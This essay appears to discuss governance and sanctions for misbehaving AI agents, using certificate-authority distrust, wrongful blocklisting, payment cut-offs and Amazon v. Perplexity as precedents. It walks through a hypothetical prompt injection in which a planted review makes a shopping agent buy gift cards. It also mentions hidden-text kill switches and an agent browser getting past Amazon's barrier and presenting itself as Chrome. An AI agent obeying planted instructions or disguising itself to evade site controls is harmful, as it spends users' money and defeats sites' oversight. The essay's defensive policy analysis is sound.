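These objections apply to punishing the software. Its operator and developer can still lose money and customers, and Kolt cites two legal scholars who argue that companies that make AI systems may be highly sensitive to their reputations. A gatekeeper can therefore try to deter the people and companies while containing the agent.

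Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, have more confidence in technical limits. They argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, so engineers should use agency law as a list of harms to prevent instead of trying to make agents respond to incentives and penalties. One of their methods is to limit agents through APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests a service from another. A shop's API might let an agent buy one gift card but not a thousand. Another is to train the underlying model to refuse harmful requests.

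This is a good approach where agents use an API. But an agent that clicks through a shop's ordinary pages can do whatever a human customer can, so the shop has to build the same limit into its checkout. Training does little against a criminal, who can choose another model.

### From a warning to exclusion

A gatekeeper can increase the pressure in six steps:

1. **Warning.** It tells the operator and developer what happened and what to fix. This depends on somebody reading the message and wanting to act on it.
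2. **Rate limit.** It restricts how many requests or purchases the agent can make in a given time.
3. **Required human confirmation.** A person has to approve risky actions, such as payments, on a screen that the agent doesn't control. This can stop a hijacked agent, but a criminal operator will simply approve.
4. **Loss of verified status.** Sites treat the agent like any unknown visitor, as happened when Cloudflare delisted Perplexity. An agent that never had verified status loses nothing.
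5. **Suspension.** The gatekeeper refuses the agent for a fixed period or until the developer repairs it.
6. **Exclusion.** The gatekeeper refuses it with no end date.

How well a rate limit contains an agent depends on what the limit applies to. Suppose an operator wants to test 1,000 stolen cards and a shop allows ten attempts an hour from each account. With one account, the job takes 100 hours, and many of the cards may stop working before it finishes. With 100 accounts, it takes one hour. The limit is useful only if accounts are hard to get or the shop applies it to something the accounts share.

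*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) contains the most detailed recent proposal for graduated sanctions on agents. It sets out rules for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. Many agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent may not know that it was warned an hour ago. Johnson's system therefore enforces restrictions itself and lets agents and operators look up their current standing. At the higher sanction levels, it notifies the operator, who can pause and repair the agent.

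Johnson's ladder of sanctions runs from warnings through rate limits and loss of privileges to bans. Serious violations count for more than minor ones, so an occasional formatting error shouldn't lead to a ban. A gatekeeper on the web would also need to skip steps in urgent cases, such as when an agent is emptying customers' accounts and a warning would be no use.

Johnson also proposes a quarantine for agents that seem broken rather than hostile. Random errors suggest a malfunction, while a consistent bias suggests intent. A quarantined agent has less influence and its contributions go to the back of the queue, but the episode doesn't count towards a ban unless the operator fails to repair the agent in time. An attacker could make deliberate harm look random, but the time limit at least stops this from working indefinitely.

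Nobody knows yet how well this ladder of sanctions works. Johnson tested other parts of the system in a simulation with 100 agents, but did not test the sanctions. The best evidence on escalating sanctions against a company that many innocent people depend on comes from an older part of the web.

### How browser makers dropped Symantec

A certificate authority checks who controls a website and issues it a certificate, a signed file that lets browsers confirm they have reached the right site. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they accept, and visitors see a full-page warning if a site's certificate comes from an authority that isn't listed. Removing an authority from the lists therefore ends its business with public websites, but it first harms site owners who bought their certificates in good faith.

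In January 2017, a post on a public Mozilla discussion group drew attention to questionable certificates from Symantec, which also sold certificates under names such as GeoTrust, Thawte and RapidSSL. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that the investigation found Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. Google lost confidence in Symantec's certificates because these failures continued a pattern of problems over several years, including a separate incident in 2015.

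Immediate removal would have broken a large part of the web. A scan by the security company Rapid7 (2017) found more than 7 million unexpired certificates from Symantec and two of its brands. After months of public debate, Google settled on a timetable with four stages:

1. In October 2017, Chrome's tools for web developers would start to flag the certificates that were due to fail first.
2. From 1 December 2017, Chrome would not accept new certificates from Symantec's old system. Another authority, DigiCert, would issue replacements from a separate one.
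3. In April 2018, Chrome would reject certificates issued before June 2016. Rapid7 estimated that this would affect nearly 525,000 certificates.
4. In October 2018, Chrome would reject everything else from the old system.

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes the certificates in the third stage as the most at risk. The final stage reached a small percentage of Chrome users at first and the rest over several weeks, which gave site owners time to respond to complaints. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) explains that businesses could also switch off the block on their own computers until January 2019. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of rebuilding it.

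Other browser makers agreed to a similar plan. *Mozilla's Plan for Symantec Roots* (Markham, 2017) set out matching stages for Firefox, so site owners couldn't avoid the problem by telling visitors to switch browsers.

Many site owners did not replace their Symantec certificates despite more than a year's notice. In July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular sites still used certificates that were about to fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. In October the figure was still well over 1%, or more than 10,000 sites, although DigiCert was offering free replacements. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* (2018) therefore announced that the last stage would be postponed to the next version of Firefox. The likely harm to Symantec's innocent customers had in effect delayed the sanction against it, and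 Mozilla accepted that the delay would leave users at greater risk.

### Entrust and the cases since

Browser makers handled Entrust differently. They let existing certificates run until they expired and rejected only new ones.

Entrust's mistakes were less alarming than Symantec's. In one incident it issued 322 certificates that gave the wrong state or locality for the customer's legal registration. The industry's rules required it to cancel faulty certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. Entrust missed the deadline after eight customers resisted, some because they had frozen changes to their systems at the end of the year.

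Mozilla (2024) said that a newer series of incidents at Entrust were relatively minor at first but that Entrust's response made them much worse. Entrust had deliberately continued to issue faulty certificates and was slow to cancel them, even though it had promised in 2020 to fix the same kinds of problems. Mozilla gave Entrust until 7 June 2024 to submit a report explaining the causes and setting deadlines for improvements and measurable criteria for judging progress.

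Anyone could question the report on Mozilla's public mailing list. One participant listed seven promises Entrust had made in 2020 and showed that the new plan repeated several of them almost word for word. Entrust then submitted a revised report.

Chrome's decision came on 27 June. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, listed nine kinds of failure, including late reporting, broken commitments and a habit of blaming others, and linked each to public incident reports. Dickson called the revised report "superficially improved" but found no convincing evidence of change in it.

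Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would keep accepting Entrust certificates issued up to 11 November 2024 and show a full-page warning for later ones. Site owners could wait until their current certificate was about to expire and then buy the next one elsewhere. Businesses could keep trusting Entrust on their own computers.

Mozilla followed on 31 July with a cut-off of 30 November for Firefox. *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) also described how Entrust could regain trust, beginning with a candid account of its failures and with commitments that outsiders could measure. Entrust had meanwhile arranged to check applicants on behalf of another authority, SSL.com. Mozilla supported this because SSL.com would issue the certificates and answer for any incidents. The arrangement let Entrust keep serving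 customers without the power to issue certificates, which it had misused.

Programs other than the main browsers applied the cut-off less consistently. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, found that many of them copied Mozilla's list of authorities but ignored or misread the date. Most would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, and some would reject the old ones as well as the new. An email server could therefore lose connections because of a sanction that was not meant to affect it.

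Ayer also noted that Firefox relied on the issue date written in the certificate, which the authority could falsify to get around the cut-off. Chrome used the earliest timestamp from public certificate logs, which is harder to backdate. But certificates could last at most 398 days, so any that Firefox still accepted would expire by 2 January 2026. Ayer concluded that this kind of cut-off suits an authority that has fallen short of the required standards but isn't immediately dangerous.

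Google used the same method in 2025 against two certificate authorities, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cited a pattern of compliance failures and unmet promises. Google announced the decision on 30 May and set the cut-off at 31 July, giving the two companies two months, compared with Entrust's four and a half.

The method has since become routine. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) makes a dated cut-off the normal way to phase out an authority or practice, and gives 90 days' notice for some technical breaches. In a July case on Bugzilla (2026), Mozilla's public incident tracker, Chrome found that certificates from the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional broke a new rule. Chrome set a cut-off of 30 September, and Firmaprofesional decided to leave the programme instead of seeking an exemption.

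### Applying the method to agent services

The public record is the part most worth copying. None of Entrust's early mistakes would have justified removal, but years of public reports showed that it repeatedly broke the same promises. If sites reported agent incidents to a shared public record, gatekeepers could distinguish a service with a brief run of problems from one that repeatedly fails to fix them. The developer could respond publicly to each report, and other gatekeepers could decide for themselves whether the evidence justified a sanction.

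Applying sanctions in stages, on dates announced in advance, would also help. A gatekeeper could announce that it would stop accepting purchases through an agent service in 60 days unless the developer met specific conditions. Users would have time to choose another agent, and a developer that fixed the fault would keep its customers.

The protection for existing certificates is harder to apply to agents. A certificate that Entrust issued correctly in October 2024 was no more dangerous in December, but an agent can be hijacked on its next visit however long its user has had an account. Letting existing users continue as before would leave many of them exposed. A safer version would let them keep using the agent to search and compare prices, but require confirmation for payments and refuse new users. Sites could apply this only if the agent service told them which users were new.

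Certificate authorities also follow a detailed common rulebook, undergo audits and file public incident reports. Gatekeepers have no equivalent rulebook for agents, so a developer they sanction could reasonably complain that it had displeased a powerful company without breaking any rule.

The biggest difference is that a browser shows a warning unless it recognises the certificate authority, whereas most websites admit visitors unless they have a reason to refuse them. An authority therefore can't avoid the sanction by hiding its name, but an agent service that loses its verified status can stop signing requests and try to pass as an ordinary browser. Removal from a list would be as effective against agents as it is against certificate authorities only if sites refused unknown agents by default, at least at the checkout.

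### A hijacked shopping agent

Suppose 2 million people use a shopping agent that signs its requests. Over a week, a planted product review hijacks 500 of their sessions, and in each one the agent buys a $200 gift card for the attacker, for a total of $100,000. If every session belongs to a different person, excluding the whole product would cut off 3,999 other users for every victim.

A content delivery network that protects several of the shops could proceed as follows:

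1. The shops report a burst of similar gift card purchases from the same signed address. The network starts to require approval on the shopper's own phone for gift cards bought through this agent. Other purchases continue.
2. The network sends the developer the times and signatures of the suspicious requests. The developer matches them to its logs and finds that all 500 sessions had read the same review.
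3. The developer ends those sessions, withdraws the agents' permission to pay and tells the users. It leaves their accounts open because they are victims. It also checks each agent's saved memory, in case the planted instruction has survived there.
4. The shop deletes the review. The developer changes the agent, and the network tests the new version against copies of the attack.
5. After two weeks without another case, the network drops the approval requirement.

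The temporary restriction is a small burden on honest users. If they make 2 million purchases a week and 1% are gift cards, the network asks for 20,000 approvals. At 15 seconds each, the approvals take users about 83 hours in total, whereas a full block would stop all 2 million purchases. The developer still has to fix the agent, because if one user in ten approves without reading, another 500 hijackings would produce 50 purchases, worth $10,000.

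If the developer ignores the reports, the network has grounds to go further. It could withdraw the agent's verified status after a week, then set a date after which it will refuse new users at the checkout, and finally refuse all purchases through the agent. By then, the developer's inaction would justify the sanction more than the original attack would, as with Entrust.

If the logs instead showed that all 500 sessions came from three recently opened accounts, the users would appear to be responsible, and the developer should suspend those accounts while it investigates.

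### Where sanctioned operators go

Sanctions can move misconduct elsewhere without ending it. An operator expelled from one agent service can sign up with another, and will probably look for one with looser checks. The sanction still helps if moving takes time or money. Suppose a service expels 1,000 abusive operators, and 600 resume elsewhere, each committing half as much abuse as before. Their total abuse falls by 70%, although the service would record a fall of 100%.

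When an expelled operator moves to another service, any abuse that continues can be harder to trace if the new service keeps poor logs or doesn't answer complaints. Services therefore have reason to warn one another about operators they have expelled for serious abuse. Gatekeepers should avoid punishing signed agents so harshly that developers are better off not signing.

An operator can stop using agent services by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and running an agent on a rented or home computer. The developer then has no account to cancel and can't recall the copy. Websites can still limit what any visitor does, and if the computer is rented, the rental company can close the operator's account. One stopgap is AutoGuard, which hides text in a web page to make a malicious agent's model recognise the task as harmful and stop. It succeeded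 more than 80% of the time in Lee and Park's *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents* (2026), but the tests assumed the attacker didn't know about it.

Operators can also use agent services and hosting companies in other countries, where the authorities may be slow to help or have different rules. A foreign developer with few customers in the gatekeeper's market would lose little if banned from it. But a limit at a shop's checkout applies to every visitor, including agents running abroad.

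## Correcting mistakes and limiting overreach

A gatekeeper that can turn away most of a business's customers within an hour can do so by mistake, or when the business has broken no law.

### Wrongly listed sites

On 31 January 2009, Google labeled nearly every search result "This site may harm your computer". Somebody had added a single slash to its list of harmful sites, and a slash on its own matches every web address. Search Engine Land's *Google Gets Fearful, Flags Entire Internet As Malware Briefly* quotes Google's explanation that the change went out in stages, so each user saw the labels for about 40 minutes.

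Google's engineers restored the old file themselves, so site owners didn't have to ask for anything. Gaither (2009), in *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’*, reported that the company apologized and promised stronger checks on the file. The warning page linked to StopBadware, a non-profit that helped Google set its criteria, but Dark Reading reported that the rush of visitors knocked StopBadware's site offline, which made it harder for people to get an explanation.

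When Google wrongly flags a small project, the mistake may be obvious only to that project. In October 2025, Google's Safe Browsing list flagged every site under immich.cloud, a domain belonging to Immich, a free photo-storage program that people run on their own servers. *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) describes how the developers waited a few days for the red warning to go away, then learned that they needed a Google account and Search Console to challenge it. Google had flagged the whole domain because of previews, which were temporary copies of Immich for trying out a proposed change.

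On its review form, Google asked the team to explain how it had fixed the problem, and warned that requesting a review without a fix would lead to slower reviews. A wrongly flagged owner has no fix to describe. The team replied that the pages were its own and did not imitate anyone, and Google lifted the warning a day or two later. As soon as a developer created another preview, Google flagged the domain again. The team then planned to move its previews to a separate domain so that the next mistaken warning would do less damage.

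Google accused the pages of trying to trick visitors but gave no details in its notice. Rasmussen's best guess is that Google's crawler finds each new preview's address on GitHub and mistakes the page for a fake. In *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous*, It's FOSS suspected a faulty encryption setting, but the error it had seen arose because Immich had already abandoned those addresses.

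Chrome, Safari and Firefox all use Google's list, so one wrong entry reaches most of the world's browsers. Firefox downloads updates about every 30 minutes, according to Mozilla's *How does built-in Phishing and Malware Protection work?*, and checks that a site is still listed before blocking it. Corrections should therefore spread as quickly as mistakes, but they don't always. In March 2026 Safari began warning people about a travel site called openvan.camp. The site's developer removed an advertising network that had caused trouble, and Google's list showed the site as clean. In *Safari shows "Fraudulent Website Warning" for clean domain* (2026), the developer complained that Safari was still showing the warning more than a week later. This is one person's account, but it shows how an owner can be cleared by Google and still have to ask other companies that use its list to remove their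 warnings.

### Payment cut-offs of lawful speech

Better software could prevent many of these mistakes, but it wouldn't help a business that a gatekeeper deliberately cut off for doing something legal.

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing American diplomatic cables in November 2010. Within about ten days PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it, although nobody had charged WikiLeaks with a crime. The companies pointed to their own rules. PayPal's terms barred accounts that encouraged illegal activity, and one of its executives cited a State Department letter that described the leak as a continuing violation of American law. Mastercard had a similar rule, and Visa said it was suspending payments while it investigated.

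WikiLeaks said in 2011 that the blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue. By then the US Treasury had decided that it had no grounds to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list, but the blockade continued. DataCell, a company that collected donations for WikiLeaks, sued Visa's Icelandic partner for breach of contract and won in Iceland's Supreme Court in 2013, more than two years after the cut-off.

The *Backpage* case involved more direct pressure from an official. Backpage was an American classified ads website with eleven sections, one of them for adult services. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, believed that many of the adult ads were for prostitution and that some sold children. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard instead, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy ads on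 such sites. His letter cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name a contact person within a week. Two days later his office announced that both networks had cut all ties with Backpage, which meant that people could no longer use those cards to buy lawful ads there either, such as one for a yard sale.

In the Seventh Circuit's *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015), Judge Posner wrote that an official may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it with legal penalties to suppress someone else's speech. Visa denied that it had felt threatened, but one of its employees had written that the messages from the sheriff's office "could easily be taken for blackmail".

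Posner also explained why Visa and Mastercard gave in to a county sheriff. Backpage had revenue of about $135 million in 2014, while the two card networks together had more than $22 billion. Even if the networks had kept 2% of everything Backpage earned, they would have made $2.7 million, or about 0.01% of their revenue. A lawsuit or bad publicity could have cost them far more. A gatekeeper that earns so little from a customer has a reason to drop any such customer accused of wrongdoing, whether or not the accusation is true.

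The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit stops Cook County sheriff’s campaign against adult ads* reported that the court ordered the sheriff and his staff not to threaten payment companies. The court didn't order the companies to take Backpage back. Dart's suspicions had some basis, since federal agents seized the site in 2018 and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution. But that case was against Backpage itself, which could answer the charges. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed the line between persuasion and coercion in a case about a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association.

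The First Amendment restrains officials but not private campaigners. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, published an open letter about the online game shops Steam and itch.io. The group asked payment companies to stop serving sites that sold games about rape, incest and child abuse. Valve, which owns Steam, removed hundreds of games from the shop and added a rule against content that broke its payment companies' standards. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search without warning their developers, and began showing the free ones again about a week later.

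Collective Shout argued that such games make sexual violence seem normal and that payment companies shouldn't profit from them. A private company also has a fair claim to decide what its name is attached to. Critics, including many game developers, replied that the removals had included legal games, some of them serious works about abuse or sexuality. They also objected to letting card networks decide what adults may buy.

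Mastercard then denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restriction, and said it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve answered that it had dealt with payment processors, never directly with Mastercard, and that the processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. Both accounts can be true. If a network writes a vague rule, a processor that fears a penalty may read it broadly, and a shop that fears losing its processor may read it more broadly still. The developer of a removed game then can't find anyone who admits to making the decision.

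### The American order on fair banking

American policy has since turned against cut-offs of this kind, at least by banks. An executive order of August 2025 required regulators to stop considering "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad. According to Cahill's *New Executive Order Targets Political Discrimination in Financial Services* (2025), it also required them to act against institutions that had restricted services over a customer's political or religious beliefs.

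In April 2026 two bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), turned the first part into a final rule. They may no longer mark a bank down for reputation risk or encourage it to close an account because of the customer's views or unpopular but lawful business. As Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) explains, the rule binds only the regulators. A bank may still drop a customer to protect its own reputation, as long as no official has improperly pressed it to. The rule would restrain a bank examiner who behaved like Sheriff Dart, but it wouldn't require Steam to restore a game it had removed.

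The OCC has also investigated the banks themselves. In December 2025 it was reviewing nearly 100,000 consumer complaints (OCC, 2025). American Banker's *OCC says banks limited ties to controversial sectors* lists firearms makers, pornographers, private prisons and the tobacco industry among the businesses that banks had treated as a risk to their image. In October 2026 the OCC concluded that all nine of the largest national banks had policies that may have led them to refuse or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business. The Comptroller called this "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies*, 2026). His claim goes further than the finding, which doesn't by itself show how many customers the banks turned away. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to act, though Law360's *CFPB's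 Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warns that this could test the limits of its authority.

### What an affected party can demand today

A site or business wrongly blocked by a gatekeeper can usually use only the procedures the gatekeeper chooses to offer. Google, for instance, accepts Safe Browsing appeals through Search Console or, more slowly, through a web form.

The European Union's Digital Services Act creates enforceable rights against some gatekeepers. A company that hosts other people's content must give reasons when it removes or demotes content, or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. It must state the facts, the rule it relied on, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge the decision. Online platforms, which also show the content to the public, must let users complain for free for at least six months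 and can't let software alone decide those complaints. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decision isn't binding.

These duties reach only some of the companies that can punish a website or an agent:

| Gatekeeper | Usual route to correction | EU duty to give reasons and hear complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Browser warning list | Review through Search Console or a web form | Probably none |
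| Search engine | Reconsideration request, for manual penalties only | None towards a demoted site |
| App store | The store's appeal process | Both |
| Content delivery network | A request to the network or the site it protects | None for filtering visitors |
| Card network | The merchant's bank, under its contract | None |

A French developer whose game disappeared from Steam could therefore demand reasons from Steam, but not from the card network whose rule led to the decision. Even platforms are exempt in some cases. Small companies don't have to run a complaints system, and no host has to give reasons when it removes deceptive mass advertising or can't contact the person concerned. That last exception would cover many anonymous agents.

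### How American law protects blocking

American law has no general equivalent of these duties, and it makes many blocking decisions hard to challenge in court. Part A of Section 230(c)(2), in the 1996 statute that overrode the *Prodigy* ruling, protects a provider that voluntarily and in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Part B protects a company that gives others the technical means to restrict such material, and doesn't mention good faith.

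Part B became important to security companies in 2009 with *Zango v. Kaspersky*. Kaspersky's security program blocked software that Zango used to offer films, games and music, and Zango sued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that a maker of filtering software qualifies for the protection. The law firm Cooley notes that the court left open whether there was any limit on what a company could call objectionable. Judge Raymond Fisher warned separately that without a limit, a company could block a competitor, or anyone else, on a "malicious whim".

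In *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous*, the law professor Goldman calls *Zango* the main reason people rarely sue security companies for blocking them. The ruling in his title set a limit. It came from a dispute between Enigma and Malwarebytes, which both sell security software. For eight years, neither flagged the other's products. In late 2016, Malwarebytes widened its definition of a "potentially unwanted program" to include programs that users didn't seem to like. It immediately began to flag Enigma's two most popular products and, according to Enigma, stopped people from downloading them.

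In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that blocks a rival's software to suppress competition. Malwarebytes said Enigma's programs used deceptive tactics to frighten people into buying them. The court held that Enigma's accusation was enough for the case to continue, without deciding who was right. Judge Rawlinson dissented because the statute's wording contains no exception for competitors.

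A security company that loses immunity can still win the case. *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma's Lawsuit Without Section 230's Help* (Goldman, 2021) reported that a lower court dismissed Enigma's claims on their merits after two more years of litigation. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived part of the case. It treated "potentially unwanted" as an opinion but held that calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" could be a factual claim that a court can test. For a small blocklist operator, years of legal fees could be a greater danger than the final judgment, which supports Goldman's worry that security companies will become too timid. Careful wording gives them some protection, since recording that an agent made 4,000 failed payments in an hour is legally safer than calling the agent a criminal.

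It isn't clear how far Section 230 would protect companies that block agents. The statute covers restrictions on access to material. Fake reviews are material, like the unwanted emails that courts have let providers block, but an agent trying to buy shoes is a visitor, so the statute may not cover blocking it. A shop may not need immunity to refuse a visitor, since it usually has no duty to serve every program that connects to it. A company that publishes a shared list of bad agents faces more legal risk, because the agents' developers could sue it for false statements or interference with their business.

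### A checklist for sanctions on agents

Since the law guarantees so little, gatekeepers would have to adopt most safeguards voluntarily or write them into their contracts with developers. The cases above suggest six:

1. Give notice. The gatekeeper should say what it has restricted, under which rule and until when. It can act first and explain afterwards if waiting would let serious harm continue.
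2. Show the evidence. The developer needs the times of the suspicious requests and their signatures, if any, to find them in its logs. The gatekeeper can withhold details of its detection methods that would help an offender avoid them.
3. Set a deadline for review. Two days would be reasonable when an agent can't make payments, and a week for a mild rate limit. If the gatekeeper misses the deadline, it should fall back to a milder restriction, so that delay doesn't cost only the accused.
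4. Have a person decide on lasting sanctions. Software can slow an agent down or pause it for a few hours. A suspension of weeks needs a human decision, and somebody else should hear the appeal.
5. Keep the scope narrow. Google blocked all of immich.cloud because of a few previews, and the card networks cut off every ad on Backpage because of one section. A gatekeeper should have to explain why a smaller restriction wouldn't work.
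6. Publish error rates, including mistakes that nobody appealed.

The fourth safeguard has to apply only to lasting sanctions because even an accurate detector can raise thousands of false alarms a day at a large provider. Reviewers couldn't investigate them all properly, but they could examine the few dozen cases that might end in a suspension.

The European Act already makes larger online services report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but an error rate based only on appeals can be misleading. Suppose a gatekeeper suspends 10,000 agents in a year, 500 operators appeal and 300 win. The gatekeeper could report that it was wrong in 3% of cases. If an auditor examines a random sample of 400 suspensions and finds that 40 were mistakes, the true rate is about 10%, or 1,000 agents. About 700 wrongful suspensions would never have been reversed, perhaps because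 the operators didn't know about them.

### Who should receive the notice

A message sent only to the agent may never reach a person. The agent may forget it after the session, tell its user only that the shop's website isn't working, or keep trying. An agent should therefore get a short refusal in a standard format that tells it to stop and whether it may return later, and includes a case number for its user.

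The full notice should go to the operator, who is responsible for the agent, and to the developer, who can repair it. A shop can usually identify only the developer, and only if the agent signs its requests. The developer can then forward the shop's notice to the right user without telling the shop who that is. A rule would have to require the developer to forward the notice even when the developer was at fault, and occasional dummy notices would be needed to test compliance.

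If the agent is unsigned, the shop can put the case number and a link to the appeal form on the page that refuses the visit. The person behind the agent should be able to appeal without a special account, whereas Immich's developers needed one to appeal through Search Console. Operators could have their agents file thousands of appeals, so a gatekeeper could reasonably group appeals about the same incident and ask a person to confirm each one.

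### Clearing an agent after a hijacking

An operator whose agent obeyed a planted instruction has to show that the instruction came from outside and no longer has any effect. The developer's logs can establish where the instruction came from if they record the page the agent read just before it misbehaved. To end the instruction's effect, the developer should delete whatever the attacker left in the agent's memory, remove any add-ons or scheduled tasks installed during the hijacking, and replace every password and payment token the agent could have exposed.

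The gatekeeper or an independent tester can run the repaired agent against the original attack and many variations of it. If the agent passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate on attacks of that kind is probably below 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Other kinds of attack remain untested, and a 1% failure rate is still high for an agent that can spend money.

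Access should therefore return in stages. The agent could read pages and compare prices right away, but its user would have to confirm any purchases for the first 30 days. After that, normal access would resume. Attackers hijacked some hacked websites again within a month of their repair, which supports a trial period of about that length. An operator who shows that the accusation was wrong should get full access back immediately.

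The gatekeeper also has to correct its record and send the correction to every company that received the original entry. The correction should mark the case as "hijacked and repaired" or "listed in error", so that the incident doesn't count against the operator as deliberate abuse. Some recipients will miss it, as Safari apparently did with openvan.camp, so each entry should have an expiry date after which other companies must check it again or drop it.

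## Keeping gatekeepers from blocking rivals in the name of safety

A company that controls access to websites and sells its own agent can block a rival agent to protect its own, even if the rival passes every safety test. Google runs a search engine, the Chrome browser and the Safe Browsing list, and has built an agent into Chrome. Microsoft makes both SmartScreen and the Copilot assistant. Apple decides which agents to allow in its App Store and is adding AI features to its phones. Amazon has a shopping assistant for its own store and a feature called Buy for Me, which buys other brands' products on those brands' websites, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026).

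Each of these companies has good reasons to stop dangerous agents but would also gain if its rivals' agents stopped working, and a single rule can serve both interests. Suppose a browser maker requires every agent to have a second model that checks each action, as Chrome's own agent does. The rule would make agents safer, but if a small competitor needed a year to comply, the browser maker would also face less competition during that year.

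A gatekeeper that sells its own AI agent may have too much reason to police rival agents, whereas Kraakman's theory deals mainly with gatekeepers that have too little reason to police.

### Amazon sues Perplexity

The main legal test so far concerns Comet, a web browser made by Perplexity, which Cloudflare had delisted over disguised crawling. Comet's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep the Assistant out of customer accounts. Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the barrier within 24 hours, according to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

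Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive twice in September that its AI agents' visits to Amazon's websites were unauthorised. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop sending agents "to covertly intrude" into the sites (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon also wanted Perplexity's browser, Comet, to stop presenting itself as Google's Chrome, according to Search Engine Journal. Perplexity argued in response that an agent inherits its user's permissions, in a blog post titled "Bullying is not innovation".

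On 4 November Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone. The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. The CFAA lets a company sue someone who intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

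Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit held that a website may shut out another company even if users have willingly shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that continuing after a written demand to stop counted as unauthorised access.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which bars Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems while the case continues and requires the company to destroy the data it obtained there. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. Perplexity had warned the court that it could lose its "first-mover advantage" in AI shopping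 under an injunction, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

The order never took effect. Chesney had delayed it for a week, and on 17 March the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### How Comet's design decided the appeal

Three judges heard the appeal in June. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Stockopedia news report.

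The court ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. It had examined what happens when a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, a process that WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out:

1. Comet, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
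3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which contacts Amazon if it needs another page.

The court held that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, because Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The Assistant couldn't violate the CFAA itself, because the law applies to people and companies, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool, "however advanced" it might be. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains how the court distinguished *Power Ventures*, where the defendant's own systems had sent messages through Facebook.

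*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) credits a brief by Mozilla, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and others with the clearest technical account. Perplexity had compared its Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent that navigates a shop does much more. The court didn't choose between these views.

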